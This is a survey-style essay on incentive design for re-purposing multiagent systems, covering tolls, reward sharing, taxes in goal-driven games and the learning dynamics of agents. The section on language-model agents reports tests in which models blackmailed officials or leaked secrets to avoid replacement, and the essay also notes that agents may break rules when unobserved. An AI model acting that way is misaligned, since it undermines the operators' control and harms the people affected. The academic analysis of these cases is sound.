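The first 10 kg of savings requires payments worth 40 minutes, and the next 10 kg requires another 140 minutes' worth, because the hill road becomes more tempting as it empties. At the five-five split, the payments come to less than the 50 minutes that the cars save in total. But that time saving goes to the five cars on the hill road, and the designer can recover its money only if it has the right to charge them. These payments also cover only one day, and the total over many days depends on how the agents learn.

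The formula also holds when agents choose from a continuous range, if the range is closed and bounded and the payoffs are continuous. In the dilemma where each player picks a number between 0 and 1, a player who picks x_i could save x_i² by switching to 0, so any target (x_1, x_2) costs x_1² + x_2². The target (0.2, 0.7), which budget-balanced sharing could not reach, costs 0.53, and the point (1/2, 1/2), where the total loss is lowest, costs 0.5.

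The calculation is also lighter than judging a sharing matrix, since it needs only one best alternative per agent, with everyone else held fixed.

A designer who wants the target to be the *only* equilibrium has to pay slightly more than this price, though. If the designer promises each agent exactly 4 for joining the other on the slow provider, splitting up is still an equilibrium, because the agent on the fast provider gets 6 whether it stays or moves. Promising slightly more than 4 makes moving the better choice.

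### What the designer has to know and do

The designer must be able to see what the agents did and be believed by them, and all the payoffs must also be in one common unit, such as money. This last requirement is easy to overlook with software, where a point of reward may be a lot to one learning agent and very little to another. A total in points means little until the designer has converted them to a common unit. If the reward is only a number computed by the operator's own program, k measures how far the operator is distorting the old rewards rather than what it spends.

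Monderer and Tennenholtz leave open what happens if agents collude, if the system has faults or if several parties make competing promises. Their example shows the first two risks. If the agents secretly agree to share the fast provider, they collect 16 between them, including the promised 10, compared with 10 if they split up. A fault that sends agent 2 to the fast provider also costs the designer 10. Promises of just over 1 and just over 4 would have been enough, and the agents would then gain nothing by colluding. A designer should therefore promise little more than it needs to, even when it expects to pay nothing.

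A designer may also want the agents to take turns, but if it can see only their actions, it cannot check whether an agent really tossed a coin. Monderer and Tennenholtz avoid this problem by having the designer toss the coin and privately recommend an action to each agent. The designer promises large payments to agents who obey when somebody else does not, and nothing when everyone obeys. If a fair coin decides which agent gets the fast provider, each agent gets an average payoff of 5 and the designer pays nothing. If the agents instead randomise independently, in equilibrium each uses the fast provider four times out of five and averages only 3.6.

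### When several outcomes would do

An operator who would accept any of several low-emission patterns can calculate the cost of each one separately and choose the cheapest, but this may overstate the payments needed.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, describe a game that shows why. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 to player 2 if they differ. Either player can instead choose "edge", which leaves both with −1. Suppose a designer only wants to keep the players off edge. Heads is never worse than edge and sometimes better, so players who avoid dominated strategies already stay off it, and the designer pays nothing. But securing any particular one of the four acceptable outcomes costs 2, since the loser would gain 2 by switching.

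Finding the cheapest promises for a set of outcomes is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm is fast on every case. Monderer and Tennenholtz announced this result, but later researchers found an error in the proof. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, give a new proof that the problem is NP-hard even with two players and a budget of zero. For each unwanted strategy, the designer has to choose which acceptable strategy will dominate it, and each choice affects what the others cost.

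The original work also gave a fast algorithm for an "exact" version, in which every acceptable strategy must remain undominated. That algorithm can return promises that cost more than necessary, and Chen and colleagues show that the exact version is NP-hard too. Local interactions do not make the original problem easier in general, because it stays hard when each agent has two actions and depends on only three others. Chen and colleagues also repair an efficient algorithm for many games with few players and few strategies. An operator with a large fleet will usually have to choose a specific target by other means and use the price formula, which gives an upper limit on the cost of the whole set.

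### Systems that run for many steps

In a game with many steps, an agent's strategy is a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The price formula still applies in principle if the designer treats each policy as a single strategy. Each agent's term in the formula is then the most it could gain by switching policies while the others keep theirs. A standard single-agent learning algorithm can estimate this gain, but it will understate the price if it misses the best alternative policy. The designer must also be able to read the agents' policies, as an operator can when the agents are its own software.

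Wu and colleagues instead measure the cost by how far the designer moves the table of payoffs from the original. The designer edits the table directly and tries to change it as little as possible. The target can include randomised behaviour, and the designer can also set a range for the game's value, which is what player 1 wins from player 2 on average at equilibrium.

In a one-shot zero-sum game, a target with value v is the unique equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

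- Every action that a player uses in the target gives player 1 an average of exactly v against the other player's target behaviour.
- Every unused action leaves the player who switches to it strictly worse off.
- The block of payoffs for the used actions, bordered by a row and a column of ones with suitable signs, forms an invertible matrix.

Suppose player 1 wins 2 if both players show heads, wins 1 if both show tails and loses 1 otherwise. At equilibrium, each player shows heads two times in five, and player 1 wins 0.2 per round on average. A designer wants a fair game in which both players show heads half the time. The first condition then requires the four payoffs to be a, −a, −a and a. The third condition excludes a = 0, which would make every behaviour an equilibrium. The smallest total change that works is to set a = 1, which only lowers the payoff of 2 to 1.

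Invertibility is awkward to impose in an optimisation, so Wu and colleagues leave it out at first. This gives a convex problem with linear constraints, which standard methods can solve efficiently. They then add a small random perturbation that preserves the other conditions. The result is invertible with probability 1, and its cost is close to the minimum. In the one-shot case, having equal numbers of actions is both necessary and sufficient, as long as the permitted range for the value includes a number strictly between the payoff limits.

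They extend the method to Markov games, in which actions also determine which situation comes next. The target must then be an equilibrium from every situation at every step, including situations that the players will rarely or never reach. If the cost is the sum of all the edits, it includes the full change to payoffs in those situations. By that measure, the two promises of 10 in the service-provider example would cost 20, although the designer never pays them. Monderer and Tennenholtz's k suits a designer who is paying in money, while the size of the edits is a better measure for one who worries about disturbing carefully tuned rewards. However, few systems that someone would want to re-purpose are two-player zero-sum games, so the method itself does not carry over to a fleet.

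### One incentive for everybody

So far the designer could make a different promise to each agent, but often it can't. For example, a website owner who wants visitors to see certain pages in a certain order can change the site, but every visitor sees the same changes. Dufton and Larson (2009), in *Multiagent Policy Teaching*, study this problem for agents that share an environment but do not affect each other.

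Each agent i has a known reward R_i for each state of the environment, and it plans perfectly. The designer adds the same bonus Δ(s) ≥ 0 to every agent's reward in state s. To teach the target policy π to all of them, it needs, for every agent i and every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹(R_i + Δ) ≥ ε,

in every state where π does not already choose a. P_π and P_a are the tables of probabilities for moving between states under π and under action a. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and ε is a small positive margin. The inverse matrix turns the rewards in each state into long-run totals under π. Each row therefore compares following π with taking action a once and then returning to π.

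The bonus Δ has the same coefficients in every agent's version of a row, and only the constant that comes from R_i differs. The designer can therefore keep the strictest version of each row and drop the rest. A linear program then finds the cheapest bonus, subject to limits on the bonus's size and on what each agent is expected to collect. The program doesn't grow with the number of agents. If it has no solution, no permitted bonus will teach the policy to every agent.

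When the program has no solution, either the limits on the bonus are too tight or no reward based on states can make the target policy strictly best. Running the program again without the limits shows which it is. The failure doesn't necessarily mean that the agents want incompatible things, because if any reward function makes the target policy strictly best, a large enough multiple of it will outweigh all the differences between the agents. Adding a large enough constant to the bonus in every state makes it non-negative without changing anyone's choices.

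Mostly, then, the designer loses money by paying everyone the same bonus. Suppose three visitors prefer another page to the intended one by 1, 3 and 10. Separate payments would total just over 14. A common bonus has to exceed 10 for each visitor, so it would total just over 30. If the designer can spend no more than 5 per visitor, it can teach only the first two, with a common bonus of just over 3 each.

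Finding the largest teachable group is harder with many states, because one agent may need a large bonus in one state and a second agent in another, while the budget covers only one of them. Dufton and Larson try subsets of agents from largest to smallest and stop at the first for which the linear program has a solution. With 20 agents, that could mean solving more than a million linear programs.

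The researchers tested the full program on a grid where the target policy was to take the shortest path to the centre. Calculation time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Every agent learned the target policy, but the researchers had set the budget high enough to make this possible, so the tests don't show how often a mixed group can be taught.

A designer who would accept similar behaviour can instead try to match the agents' long-run positions as closely as possible to those under the target policy. Solving this problem exactly quickly becomes impractical. On the same grid, simulated annealing, a randomised search that accepts some bad steps early on, came within 0.01% of the best possible score in reasonable time.

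A common bonus also can't divide work between identical agents that don't interact, because a bonus that makes one agent strictly prefer a policy makes the others strictly prefer it too. This obstacle disappears when the agents interact, which is why a single toll on the hill road can split ten identical cars between two roads.

### The same cost in shared reward

If the new goal is to maximise welfare, the designer can also measure how hard it is to achieve by how much the agents must care about each other's rewards. Apt and Schäfer add α times the total welfare to each agent's own payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which some equilibrium without randomising maximises welfare, or the limit from above if there is no smallest α. Other equilibria may remain, so this requirement is weaker than reachability.

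For each deviation from an optimal outcome that would benefit the agent making it, the α needed to discourage it is the agent's gain divided by the welfare the group loses. The optimum needs the largest of these ratios, and the level is the smallest α needed by any optimum. An optimum doesn't count if some agent would gain by moving from it to another optimum, because that move doesn't change welfare and so no α can discourage it.

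In the toy case's five-five split, a car that leaves the bypass saves itself 8 minutes but adds 2 minutes to the total delay, so the selfishness level is 8/2, or 4. Apt and Schäfer show how to rescale the altered payoffs so that they add up to the original welfare. With ten cars, each then carries 5/41 of its own delay, or about 12%, and 4/41 of every other car's, or about 10%. The cars therefore have to share their delays almost equally to reach the five-five split, which would cost the equivalent of 40 minutes in outside payments.

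The effect of group size depends on how the agents affect each other. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises every other agent's by 2, the level falls from 1 with two players to 1/17 with ten, because a cooperator in a larger group helps more people. In a public goods game where players pay into a fund that is doubled and divided equally, the level rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.98 with a hundred, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of its own contribution.

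The selfishness level is also unrelated to how badly the system performs now. For any positive selfishness level and any ratio above 1 of the best possible welfare to welfare at equilibrium, Apt and Schäfer construct a game that has both. A system can therefore be within 1% of its optimum and still need α = 99 to reach it. A designer cannot conclude from a low price of anarchy that small payments will be enough to achieve the remaining improvement.

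In some games no α is large enough. In ordinary matching pennies, welfare is always zero, so adding a multiple of it changes nothing. In the version with the edge option, every optimal outcome involves heads or tails, and in each one the loser can switch to another optimal outcome and win. Outside payments still work, at a cost of 2.

The level is also infinite for standard models of overused commons and of competing firms, but a finite α may still bring the outcome close to the optimum. When payoffs are smooth, an agent that deviates slightly from an optimum often gains in proportion to the size of the deviation, while the group loses almost nothing, so the ratio of gain to loss has no limit. In the dilemma where players pick numbers between 0 and 1, for example, each player picks α/(1 + 2α), which never reaches the optimal 1/2. But at α = 10 the total loss is about 1.002, compared with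 a minimum of 1. A designer who would accept a nearly optimal outcome should calculate how much welfare each α achieves before giving up on a game with an infinite level.

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) ask how much of its own reward each agent can keep if optimal behaviour must be a dominant strategy, which is stricter than requiring it to be an equilibrium. They call this the self-interest level. In the "symmetrical" version, every agent gives away the same proportion of its reward. The "general" version allows any pattern of transfers, and they provide an algorithm to find the smallest transfers that work. With a suitable pattern, some games become no harder to resolve as more agents join, while in others large groups have to share almost all their reward.

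The two scales give equivalent results for the public goods game. With five players and a fund that doubles contributions, the selfishness level is 0.6. Rescaling this leaves each player with 40% of its own reward, which is also the symmetrical self-interest level.

These calculations work only for games small enough to write down. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the symmetrical level in simulated worlds instead. In one, Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back faster when more are left in the patch and not at all once it is empty. In another, Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if somebody keeps a river clean.

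The researchers first trained the agents on their own rewards, adding one agent at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five runs, but groups of five to seven ate them all and the harvest collapsed. The researchers then made the agents share more and more of their reward as training continued. They took the level to be the largest share an agent could keep without the group's total reward falling significantly below the best they measured.

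In one of the seven-agent worlds, the group's total reward averaged 208 when agents kept 46% of their own reward, 295 at 33% and 540 at 29%. Sharing more than that did not raise it further. To reach the highest total, each agent could therefore keep about 29% and had to give about 12% to each of the other six. Results varied much more between runs at 46% (standard deviation 231) than at 29% (45).

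This experiment is unusually relevant to re-purposing because the agents had already learned to be selfish before their incentives changed. They adapted without training from scratch, although each stage took 18 million training steps. But the estimate comes from five runs of one learning algorithm, and the benchmark was the best total the trained agents reached, which may be below the true optimum.

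### Agents with private information

All these prices assume that the designer knows the agents' rewards. If the designer has to ask the agents what their rewards are, they have a reason to lie. For example, the designer who wants both agents on the fast provider pays each of them 1, because each gets 3 by staying and could get 4 by leaving. An agent that falsely claims it could get 6 by leaving would be paid 3 instead of 1.

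In its full form, Roberts' theorem supposes that there are at least three possible outcomes, that the agents might value them in any way at all, and that the designer wants honesty to be each agent's best policy whatever the others report. Then any rule that can lead to every outcome has to choose the outcome x that maximises

w_1 v_1(x) + … + w_n v_n(x) + c(x).

Here v_i(x) is the value that agent i reports, the weights w_i are fixed, non-negative and not all zero, and c(x) is a fixed bonus for each outcome. Short versions of the theorem often omit c(x), but it matters for a goal such as lower emissions. The operator can calculate emissions without asking anyone, so it can put them into c(x) and trade them off against passengers' reported wishes. It can also ignore the passengers and always choose the lowest-emission outcome, since that rule needs no reports. The theorem excludes rules that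 combine the reports in other ways, such as choosing whatever is best for the worst-off passenger. More rules become possible when preferences are simpler, for example if passengers differ only in what a minute of delay is worth to them.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem of 1983 covers trades between two parties who each know only their own value for the item, where the ranges of possible values overlap. Suppose one passenger holds a reserved place in a fast lane and another wants it. Without outside money, no arrangement can guarantee that the place changes hands whenever the second passenger values it more, while also making honesty an equilibrium and leaving neither passenger worse off on average for taking part. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, an outside party has to contribute 1/6 on average to meet these conditions, which equals the entire average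 gain from trade. When agents' values are private, balancing the budget therefore means giving up at least one of the other conditions, a trade-off that does not appear in calculations with known rewards.

Neither theorem limits an operator who can read the agents' rewards, and a car, unlike a trader, cannot refuse to take part. If the operator's new goal depends only on what the cars do, private preferences do not matter. The theorems do apply when the rewards stand in for people's wishes. The operator can learn a car's reward by reading its software, but not what the trip is worth to the passenger. Passengers can also leave, and owners who program their own cars can misstate their losses in the code as easily as in a questionnaire.

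An operator who knows every reward function may still not know what each agent has observed. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which an agent learns from a private signal which of two games it is in. The target, which is already an equilibrium, is for the agent to play U after one signal and D after the other. The designer sees the action but not the signal, so it must promise the same payments in both games. It has to pay at least 7 more for U than for D to make U best in the first game, and at least 1 more for D than for U to make D best in the second. No payments can do both. An operator who logs each car's sensor readings and computes the rewards afterwards can avoid this problem by making the payments depend on those readings.

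## Checking that the agents respond to incentives

The price formula for outside payments assumes that a large enough payment can change any agent's behavior. That holds for agents that weigh everything they care about on a single scale. But many artificial agents have a task to complete, and they try to save time, power or money only when choosing how to complete it. No payment can persuade such an agent to give up its goal. As Turrini (2018) points out in *Endogenous games with goals*, these agents do not automatically respond to incentives the way an economic actor would.

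### Goals first, costs second

Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues (2013), in *Incentive engineering for Boolean games*, work out what taxes can do to agents of this kind. In a Boolean game, each agent controls some true-or-false variables and has a goal, which is a logical formula that may also mention other agents' variables. Setting a variable may cost something. An outside party, the principal, can tax any setting but cannot change the goals. Let e_i be the cost plus tax of agent i's choice, and μ_i the cost plus tax of its most expensive choice. Its utility is then

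- 1 + μ_i − e_i if its goal is met,
- −e_i if its goal is not met.

The first number is always at least 1 and the second is never above 0, so the goal comes first whatever the taxes are.

For example, suppose agent 1 controls p, agent 2 controls q, and both have the goal p. Neither variable costs anything to set. A principal who wants p to be false taxes agent 1 by 100 for making it true. Agent 1 then gets 1 + 100 − 100 = 1 for making p true and 0 for making it false. A tax of a million would leave these payoffs unchanged. Agent 2's choice of q doesn't affect whether its goal is met, so a tax of 0.01 on making q false is enough to make it set q to true.

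Taxes can therefore sway an agent only between options that all achieve its goal, or between options that all fail to. In one of Wooldridge and colleagues' examples, agent 2 needs two variables to be false, but agent 1 controls one of them and always makes it true. Agent 2 can't reach its goal, so a tax of 10 persuades it to set its own variable true, which costs it 1.

Payments between agents work under the same condition. In Turrini's example, agent a controls one light switch and cares only about the other, which agent b controls. Turning a's switch on costs 5 and leaving it off costs 4, so a leaves it off. Agent b wants both switches on and offers to cover 3 of the cost of turning a's on. Agent a accepts, as it would any offer above 1.

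Deadlines can limit the effect of a road toll in this way. Suppose each of the ten cars in the toy example cares first about arriving within 18 minutes and only then about money. If fewer than nine cars use the hill road, a car on the bypass can switch and arrive on time, so it will. With nine on the hill road, each arrives in exactly 18 minutes, and none of them will move to the 20-minute bypass, however high the toll. The tenth car is late on either road, so a toll keeps it on the bypass. The toll can therefore cut emissions only from 30 kg to 28 kg. If the deadline is 20 minutes instead, every car meets it on either road, so even the smallest toll sends all ten to the bypass and cuts emissions to 10 kg.

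Whether a toll can change the software's choice depends on how the software puts the goal first. If it compares goals before costs, no toll is high enough. If it instead adds a penalty of 1,000 for a late arrival, a toll worth more than 1,000 will change its choice, and the price formula applies again.

Uncertainty widens this gap. An agent that refuses to trade any chance of success for money will pay any amount to raise that chance from 99.9% to 99.91%. Most choices in a real environment slightly change the odds of success, so costs would rarely determine what it does. Turrini instead gives each goal a finite bonus, large enough to rank outcomes that achieve the goal above all others in the given game. The size of the bonus then also determines how much risk the agent will accept.

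### Which new goals taxes can reach

Wooldridge and colleagues prove that, for agents that do not randomise, taxes can make the principal's objective hold in *some* equilibrium exactly when it already holds in an equilibrium of the same game with all costs removed. In the cost-free game, an agent leaves an outcome only to reach its goal. No tax can stop it from doing that, so taxes cannot stabilise an outcome that is unstable there. If an outcome is stable there, the principal can tax every other setting until no agent saves anything by leaving.

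To apply this test, the principal ignores all costs and looks for an outcome that satisfies its objective and from which no agent can deviate to reach its own goal. In the first example, p is true in every cost-free equilibrium, so a principal who wants p to be false has no need to search further.

The taxes don't have to be large. If all settings cost the same, any positive tax is enough. Otherwise, a tax slightly above the highest cost an agent could incur is enough. If a well-aimed tax that outweighs the agents' costs cannot hold them at the target, the designer can stop raising it, because a higher one won't work either.

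Some games have no cost-free equilibrium. In matching pennies, for instance, one of the two agents always has a reason to switch. Taxing those two agents doesn't help, but taxing a third might. In another example from Wooldridge and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies as long as a third agent keeps p true, which it does only because that is cheaper. A tax of 10 on keeping p true leads the third agent to make p false, and the other two can then both reach their goals.

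### Equilibria that no tax removes

A principal usually wants its objective to hold in *every* equilibrium. Suppose two robots can each use radio channel 1 or channel 2, and each robot's goal is to be on the same channel as the other. The principal wants both on channel 1. That is an equilibrium, but so is having both on channel 2, because a robot that switches to channel 1 by itself loses the connection.

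If the agents added up rewards, the designer could fix this for free, as in the service-provider example, by promising a large payment for being alone on channel 1, but goal-first robots ignore the promise.

Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge (2014), in *Hard and Soft Equilibria in Boolean Games*, call an equilibrium hard if it remains an equilibrium under every assignment of costs, and soft if it is an equilibrium under some costs but not others. An equilibrium is hard exactly when every agent with a choice to make has reached its goal and would lose it by choosing anything else. Both equilibria in the radio example are hard, while both in the p and q example are soft because agent 2 can change q without losing anything.

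Harrenstein and colleagues consider this good news, because hard equilibria should be rare given such a demanding condition, and every agent in a hard equilibrium has reached its goal. I am more concerned about engineered systems, where hard equilibria may be more common because agents often need to match each other's channels or protocols. The agents' success also does little for a designer whose new goal is different from theirs.

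Counting hard equilibria can also mislead, because the label applies to complete outcomes. If robot 1 also controls a signal light that has nothing to do with its goal, every equilibrium becomes soft, because a tax can always make robot 1 switch the light. But no tax can get the robots off channel 2. The p and q example has the same problem, since both of its equilibria are soft and p is true in both.

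The principal needs to know whether it can remove all the bad equilibria at once while keeping a good one. Wooldridge and colleagues answer this for simple taxes, where each variable has one free setting and one that costs 1. Together, the free settings describe an outcome that attracts the agents. The scheme works if, in every bad equilibrium, some agent can move closer to that outcome without changing whether its goal is met, and if there is a good equilibrium from which no agent can do so. In *Characterising the Manipulability of Boolean Games*, Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge (2017) go further and characterise all the mechanisms that make a chosen set of outcomes exactly the set of equilibria.

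When taxes fail, merging agents may work. If one controller runs both robots, it can move them to channel 1 together without breaking the connection, so a small tax on channel 2 is enough. Payments between the robots would not have helped, because they only shift costs. Harrenstein and colleagues show that if all the agents merge, an equilibrium stays hard only if it is the sole outcome that meets everyone's goals. But merging changes who makes the decisions, so it isn't strictly re-purposing.

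### Taxes over many rounds

*Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) extends these ideas to systems that run forever. In every round, all agents act at once and the system moves to a new state. Each agent's goal is a formula of linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Among the runs that meet its goal, the agent prefers those with the lowest average cost. The principal can tax combinations of actions in particular states.

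In their illustration, two robots on a grid have the single goal of never crashing into each other. The principal wants them to pick apples and carry them to a basket. Many ways of moving avoid a crash, including useless ones, so taxes can steer the robots toward those that deliver apples. If the new goal required a collision, no tax could make the robots collide as long as they could avoid it.

The principal can use a static tax, which always charges the same for the same actions in the same state, or a dynamic tax, which depends on what has happened so far. Hyland and colleagues prove that in some games a dynamic tax can ensure that every equilibrium meets an objective when no static tax can.

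A simpler case than theirs shows why. A robot delivers to bay A or bay B each round, and the principal wants two deliveries to A, then two to B, and so on. A static tax can depend only on where the robot is and where it goes next. The average tax on the desired pattern is therefore a weighted average of the taxes on three routines: always A, always B, and strict alternation. At least one of these is taxed no more than the pattern, so the principal can't make the pattern the only sensible choice. A dynamic tax can depend on the last two deliveries, so the principal can charge for every delivery after the robot breaks the pattern.

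Hyland and colleagues also give the conditions under which taxes can make an objective hold in every equilibrium. The objective must hold in at least one cost-free equilibrium, and the principal must be able to eliminate every cost-free equilibrium in which it fails. To eliminate a finite set of equilibria, the principal must give some agent a reason to leave each one without losing its goal. These moves can form a cycle only if they involve at least two agents, because a single agent cannot prefer each of two choices to the other.

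The signal light example illustrates the last condition. When both robots are on channel 2 and only robot 1 has a light, the only available moves are robot 1 switching it on and off. This cycle involves only one agent, so the principal can't remove every pure equilibrium (one in which neither robot randomises) on channel 2. If both robots have lights, the principal can tax robot 1 when the lights differ and robot 2 when they match, but only on channel 2. One robot then always wants to switch its light, so no pure equilibrium remains on that channel.

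This meets the theory's conditions, but the operator would not be satisfied. Neither robot can leave channel 2 by itself, so they might both stay there and switch their lights forever. If each robot has its light on at random half the time, staying on channel 2 is an equilibrium again. After eliminating an equilibrium, the designer still has to check what the agents do instead.

All these conditions are hard to check in large systems. An agent with 30 true-or-false variables has over a billion choices, and the principal has to search for a suitable outcome and then check every other choice each agent could make. For Boolean games, Wooldridge and colleagues show that deciding whether taxes can secure an objective in at least one equilibrium is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above the NP-complete problems, and so is deciding whether they can secure it in every equilibrium. The first problem becomes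 NP-complete if each goal is written as a list of alternatives, each of which fixes the values of certain variables.

For concurrent games, the question about some equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. The question about all equilibria is at least as hard, and Hyland and colleagues leave its upper bound open. Letting agents randomise also makes checking harder. Ianovski (2016), in *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games*, proves that even without taxes, checking whether some or all equilibria of a two-player Boolean game satisfy a formula takes exponential time in the worst case.

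These are worst cases, and a designer with a few agents and short goal formulas can still run the checks. With many agents, it is more practical to identify which choices put an agent's goal at risk and tax only the other choices.

### Agents built on language models

Designers often give a language-model agent an incentive by stating it in a prompt instead of training the model on it. For example, they might write that the agent will lose ten points for each late report. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the points may affect the agent only through that sentence.

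Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that economists already have the right tools for multiagent systems. In their setting, a supervising agent divides a task among sub-agents and combines their results. The sub-agents see prompts, tool outputs and reasoning that the supervisor does not, and their goals may differ from the supervisor's. Economists call the problem adverse selection when an agent hides what it is like before it gets the job, and moral hazard when it hides what it does afterwards.

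The standard remedy for moral hazard is to pay for results. In Rauba and colleagues' example, a mine owner cannot see whether a miner works hard, but can see whether the mine yields gold. A fixed wage gives the miner no reason to work hard, but a $100 bonus for finding gold provides one and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

The remedy works because the miner wants money. Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that language models may not be rational in this sense. They reply that developers train and deploy models to optimise objective functions, so utility maximisation describes models better than it describes people. I don't think this answers the objection, because training a model to score well on one objective doesn't make it pursue whatever number a later prompt mentions. Promised points can work like the miner's bonus only if the model acts to earn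 them.

Rauba and colleagues cite evidence that makes the assumption harder to rely on. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests in simulated settings, and models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. A model with goals like these may behave more like agent 1 than like the miner. But the tests don't settle this, because they don't show what fine or payment would have changed the models' behaviour. Rauba and colleagues offer a position and a research agenda, and don't vary an incentive themselves.

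A designer who varies an incentive has to distinguish a weak response from a misunderstanding. In the five-player public goods game with a doubled fund, a player who contributes 1 loses 0.6, so a fine for not contributing makes contributing the better choice only if it exceeds 0.6. A model that keeps its money under fines of 0.2 and 0.5 is acting as a reward-maximiser would. The designer needs to test fines on both sides of the threshold, such as 0.5 and 0.7.

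If the model still doesn't contribute at 0.7, it may have misread the rules. The designer can check by starting a separate conversation with the same prompt and asking what a player would earn by contributing and by keeping the money. If the model gets the sums wrong, it needs a clearer prompt. If it gets them right but still doesn't contribute, a clearer prompt won't help, and the designer should consider a larger fine or training the model to respond to the incentive.

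Long tasks need a second check near the end. Rauba and colleagues note that language models tend to lose information in long contexts, so a model may no longer consider a fine that the prompt mentioned at the start. The designer also can't learn how a model responds to fines if it already contributes generously without one, because there is little behaviour left to change.

### Agents that obey only because of the fine

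An agent that responds strongly to fines may still break the rule. Theorists of social order have long argued that sanctions alone do not make agents follow norms. An agent that obeys only to avoid the fine will break the rule whenever doing so is worth more than the fine it expects to pay. If a violation is worth 10 and the designer notices one in five, the fine has to exceed 50. If such an agent can tell when nobody is watching, it will break the rule then, however large the fine, while an agent that accepts the rule itself would still obey.

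Incentive designers can reply that re-purposing a system requires certain behaviour from its agents, whatever their motives. If an operator's software logs every action, the operator can notice nearly every violation, and a fine slightly larger than the gain from a violation is then enough. Some operators can also disable forbidden actions while the system runs, which works whether or not the agent cares about costs. Hyland and colleagues contrast systems of norms that do this with their own taxes.

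The reply is convincing for a fleet that reports every route to its operator. It is weaker for the sub-agents that Rauba and colleagues describe, because checking everything those agents do would remove much of the benefit of delegating to them.

### Changing one incentive first

Before calculating prices for a whole system, the designer can change one incentive for one agent and see whether its behavior changes. In the toy example, suppose five cars are on each road. A car on the hill road takes 10 minutes and would take 20 on the bypass, so a car that trades time against money should stay when the toll is worth 5 minutes and leave when it is worth 15. The operator keeps the other nine cars in place, tries each toll several times, and compares the difference in the car's choices between tolls with the variation between runs at the same toll. The operator then removes the toll to see whether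 the car goes back. A car that learns needs time to adjust, and one that learns slowly or cycles between roads may respond to the toll without settling on a road.

If the car stays on the hill road at both tolls, the operator should try a toll on one of two equally fast routes. Since the car would arrive at the same time either way, even a small toll should make it take the other route. If the car responds to this toll but not to those on the hill road, it probably puts its deadline first. The operator can then plan around the deadline or ask the passenger whether a later one would be acceptable.

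If neither toll changes the car's route, the toll may never have reached the part of the software that chooses routes. Similarly, a language model may have misread a rule or lost it from its context. Raising the toll would be pointless until the operator has found the fault.

The operator should also record each car's choices separately. In the fleet with the 18-minute deadline, a toll moves one car out of ten, and the other nine will stay on the hill road at any price. An operator who saw only the fleet's average response of 10% could wrongly expect a higher toll to move more cars.

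## Checking that learning agents will settle on the new behaviour

A system may never reach the target even if every agent responds correctly to its new rewards, because all the agents are adjusting to each other at the same time. The checks so far would miss this because they find the equilibria and the cost of creating one, but don't test whether learning leads there.

Kwon and colleagues show the problem in a game where two players each pick any number, positive or negative. The losses are:

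- ℓ_1 = x_1 x_2
- ℓ_2 = −x_1 x_2

Whatever one player loses, the other wins. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), because if either number is not 0, the other player can always lower its loss by moving further. If (0, 0) is also the designer's target, the goal is reachable without changing any rewards or making outside payments.

### Learning that circles the target

Suppose each player repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of its own loss, a rule called gradient descent. Player 1's slope is x_2 and player 2's is −x_1, so each player's step depends only on the other's position. Starting from (1, 0), player 2 increases x_2. This makes player 1's slope positive, so player 1 decreases x_1, and the two begin to circle the target.

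Reward sharing does not help. Player 1's mixed loss is (A_11 − A_21) x_1 x_2, and player 2's is (A_12 − A_22) x_1 x_2. Under budget balance, A_12 = 1 − A_11 and A_22 = 1 − A_21, so the second bracket is the first with its sign reversed. Writing c for A_11 − A_21, the new losses are c x_1 x_2 and −c x_1 x_2, which is the old game multiplied by c. With step size η, one step takes the players to x_1 − ηc x_2 and x_2 + ηc x_1. The squared distance from the target becomes

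(x_1 − ηc x_2)² + (x_2 + ηc x_1)² = (1 + η²c²)(x_1² + x_2²).

Every step therefore takes the players further away, unless c is 0, in which case neither has a reason to move. With η = 0.1 and no sharing, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far away as they started. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it. Changing the matrix during learning doesn't help either, because the factor is at least 1 whatever the weights are. This is Proposition 3.3 in Kwon and colleagues.

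Money burning gives the designer more control. Let s_1 and s_2 be the sums of the two rows of A. Then s_1 is the part of player 1's loss that still counts in somebody's reward, and s_2 is the same for player 2. For small steps, the squared distance to the equilibrium changes by about −2η(s_1 − s_2) x_1 x_2, so the players get closer to it when s_1 − s_2 and x_1 x_2 have the same sign. Because x_1 x_2 is player 1's loss, the designer has to give more total weight to the loss of whichever player is currently losing.

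A fixed matrix pulls the players inwards in half of the plane and pushes them outwards in the other half. Except in a few special cases, the players then keep circling or move off in some direction. Kwon and colleagues state in Proposition 3.4 that a matrix that changes with the players' positions can bring them in. One simple rule counts the losing player's loss in full and discards half of the other player's winnings. With very small steps, this cuts the players' distance from the centre to 71% of its previous value after each quarter turn, and to 25% after each full turn. With η = 0.1, the outward drift adds back about 6% per quarter turn, so the players still spiral inwards. But the designer has to watch the game constantly and change the weights every quarter turn.

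The failure comes from the learning rule rather than the set of equilibria, since (0, 0) is the only equilibrium for every budget-balanced matrix with c other than 0. Other learning rules do settle in this game. The failure may matter less to a designer who cares only about averages, because players who circle in very small steps are on average exactly at the target.

### Steering learners with payments

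A designer may not know which learning rule the agents use. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, assume only that the agents have no regret. An agent's regret after T rounds is

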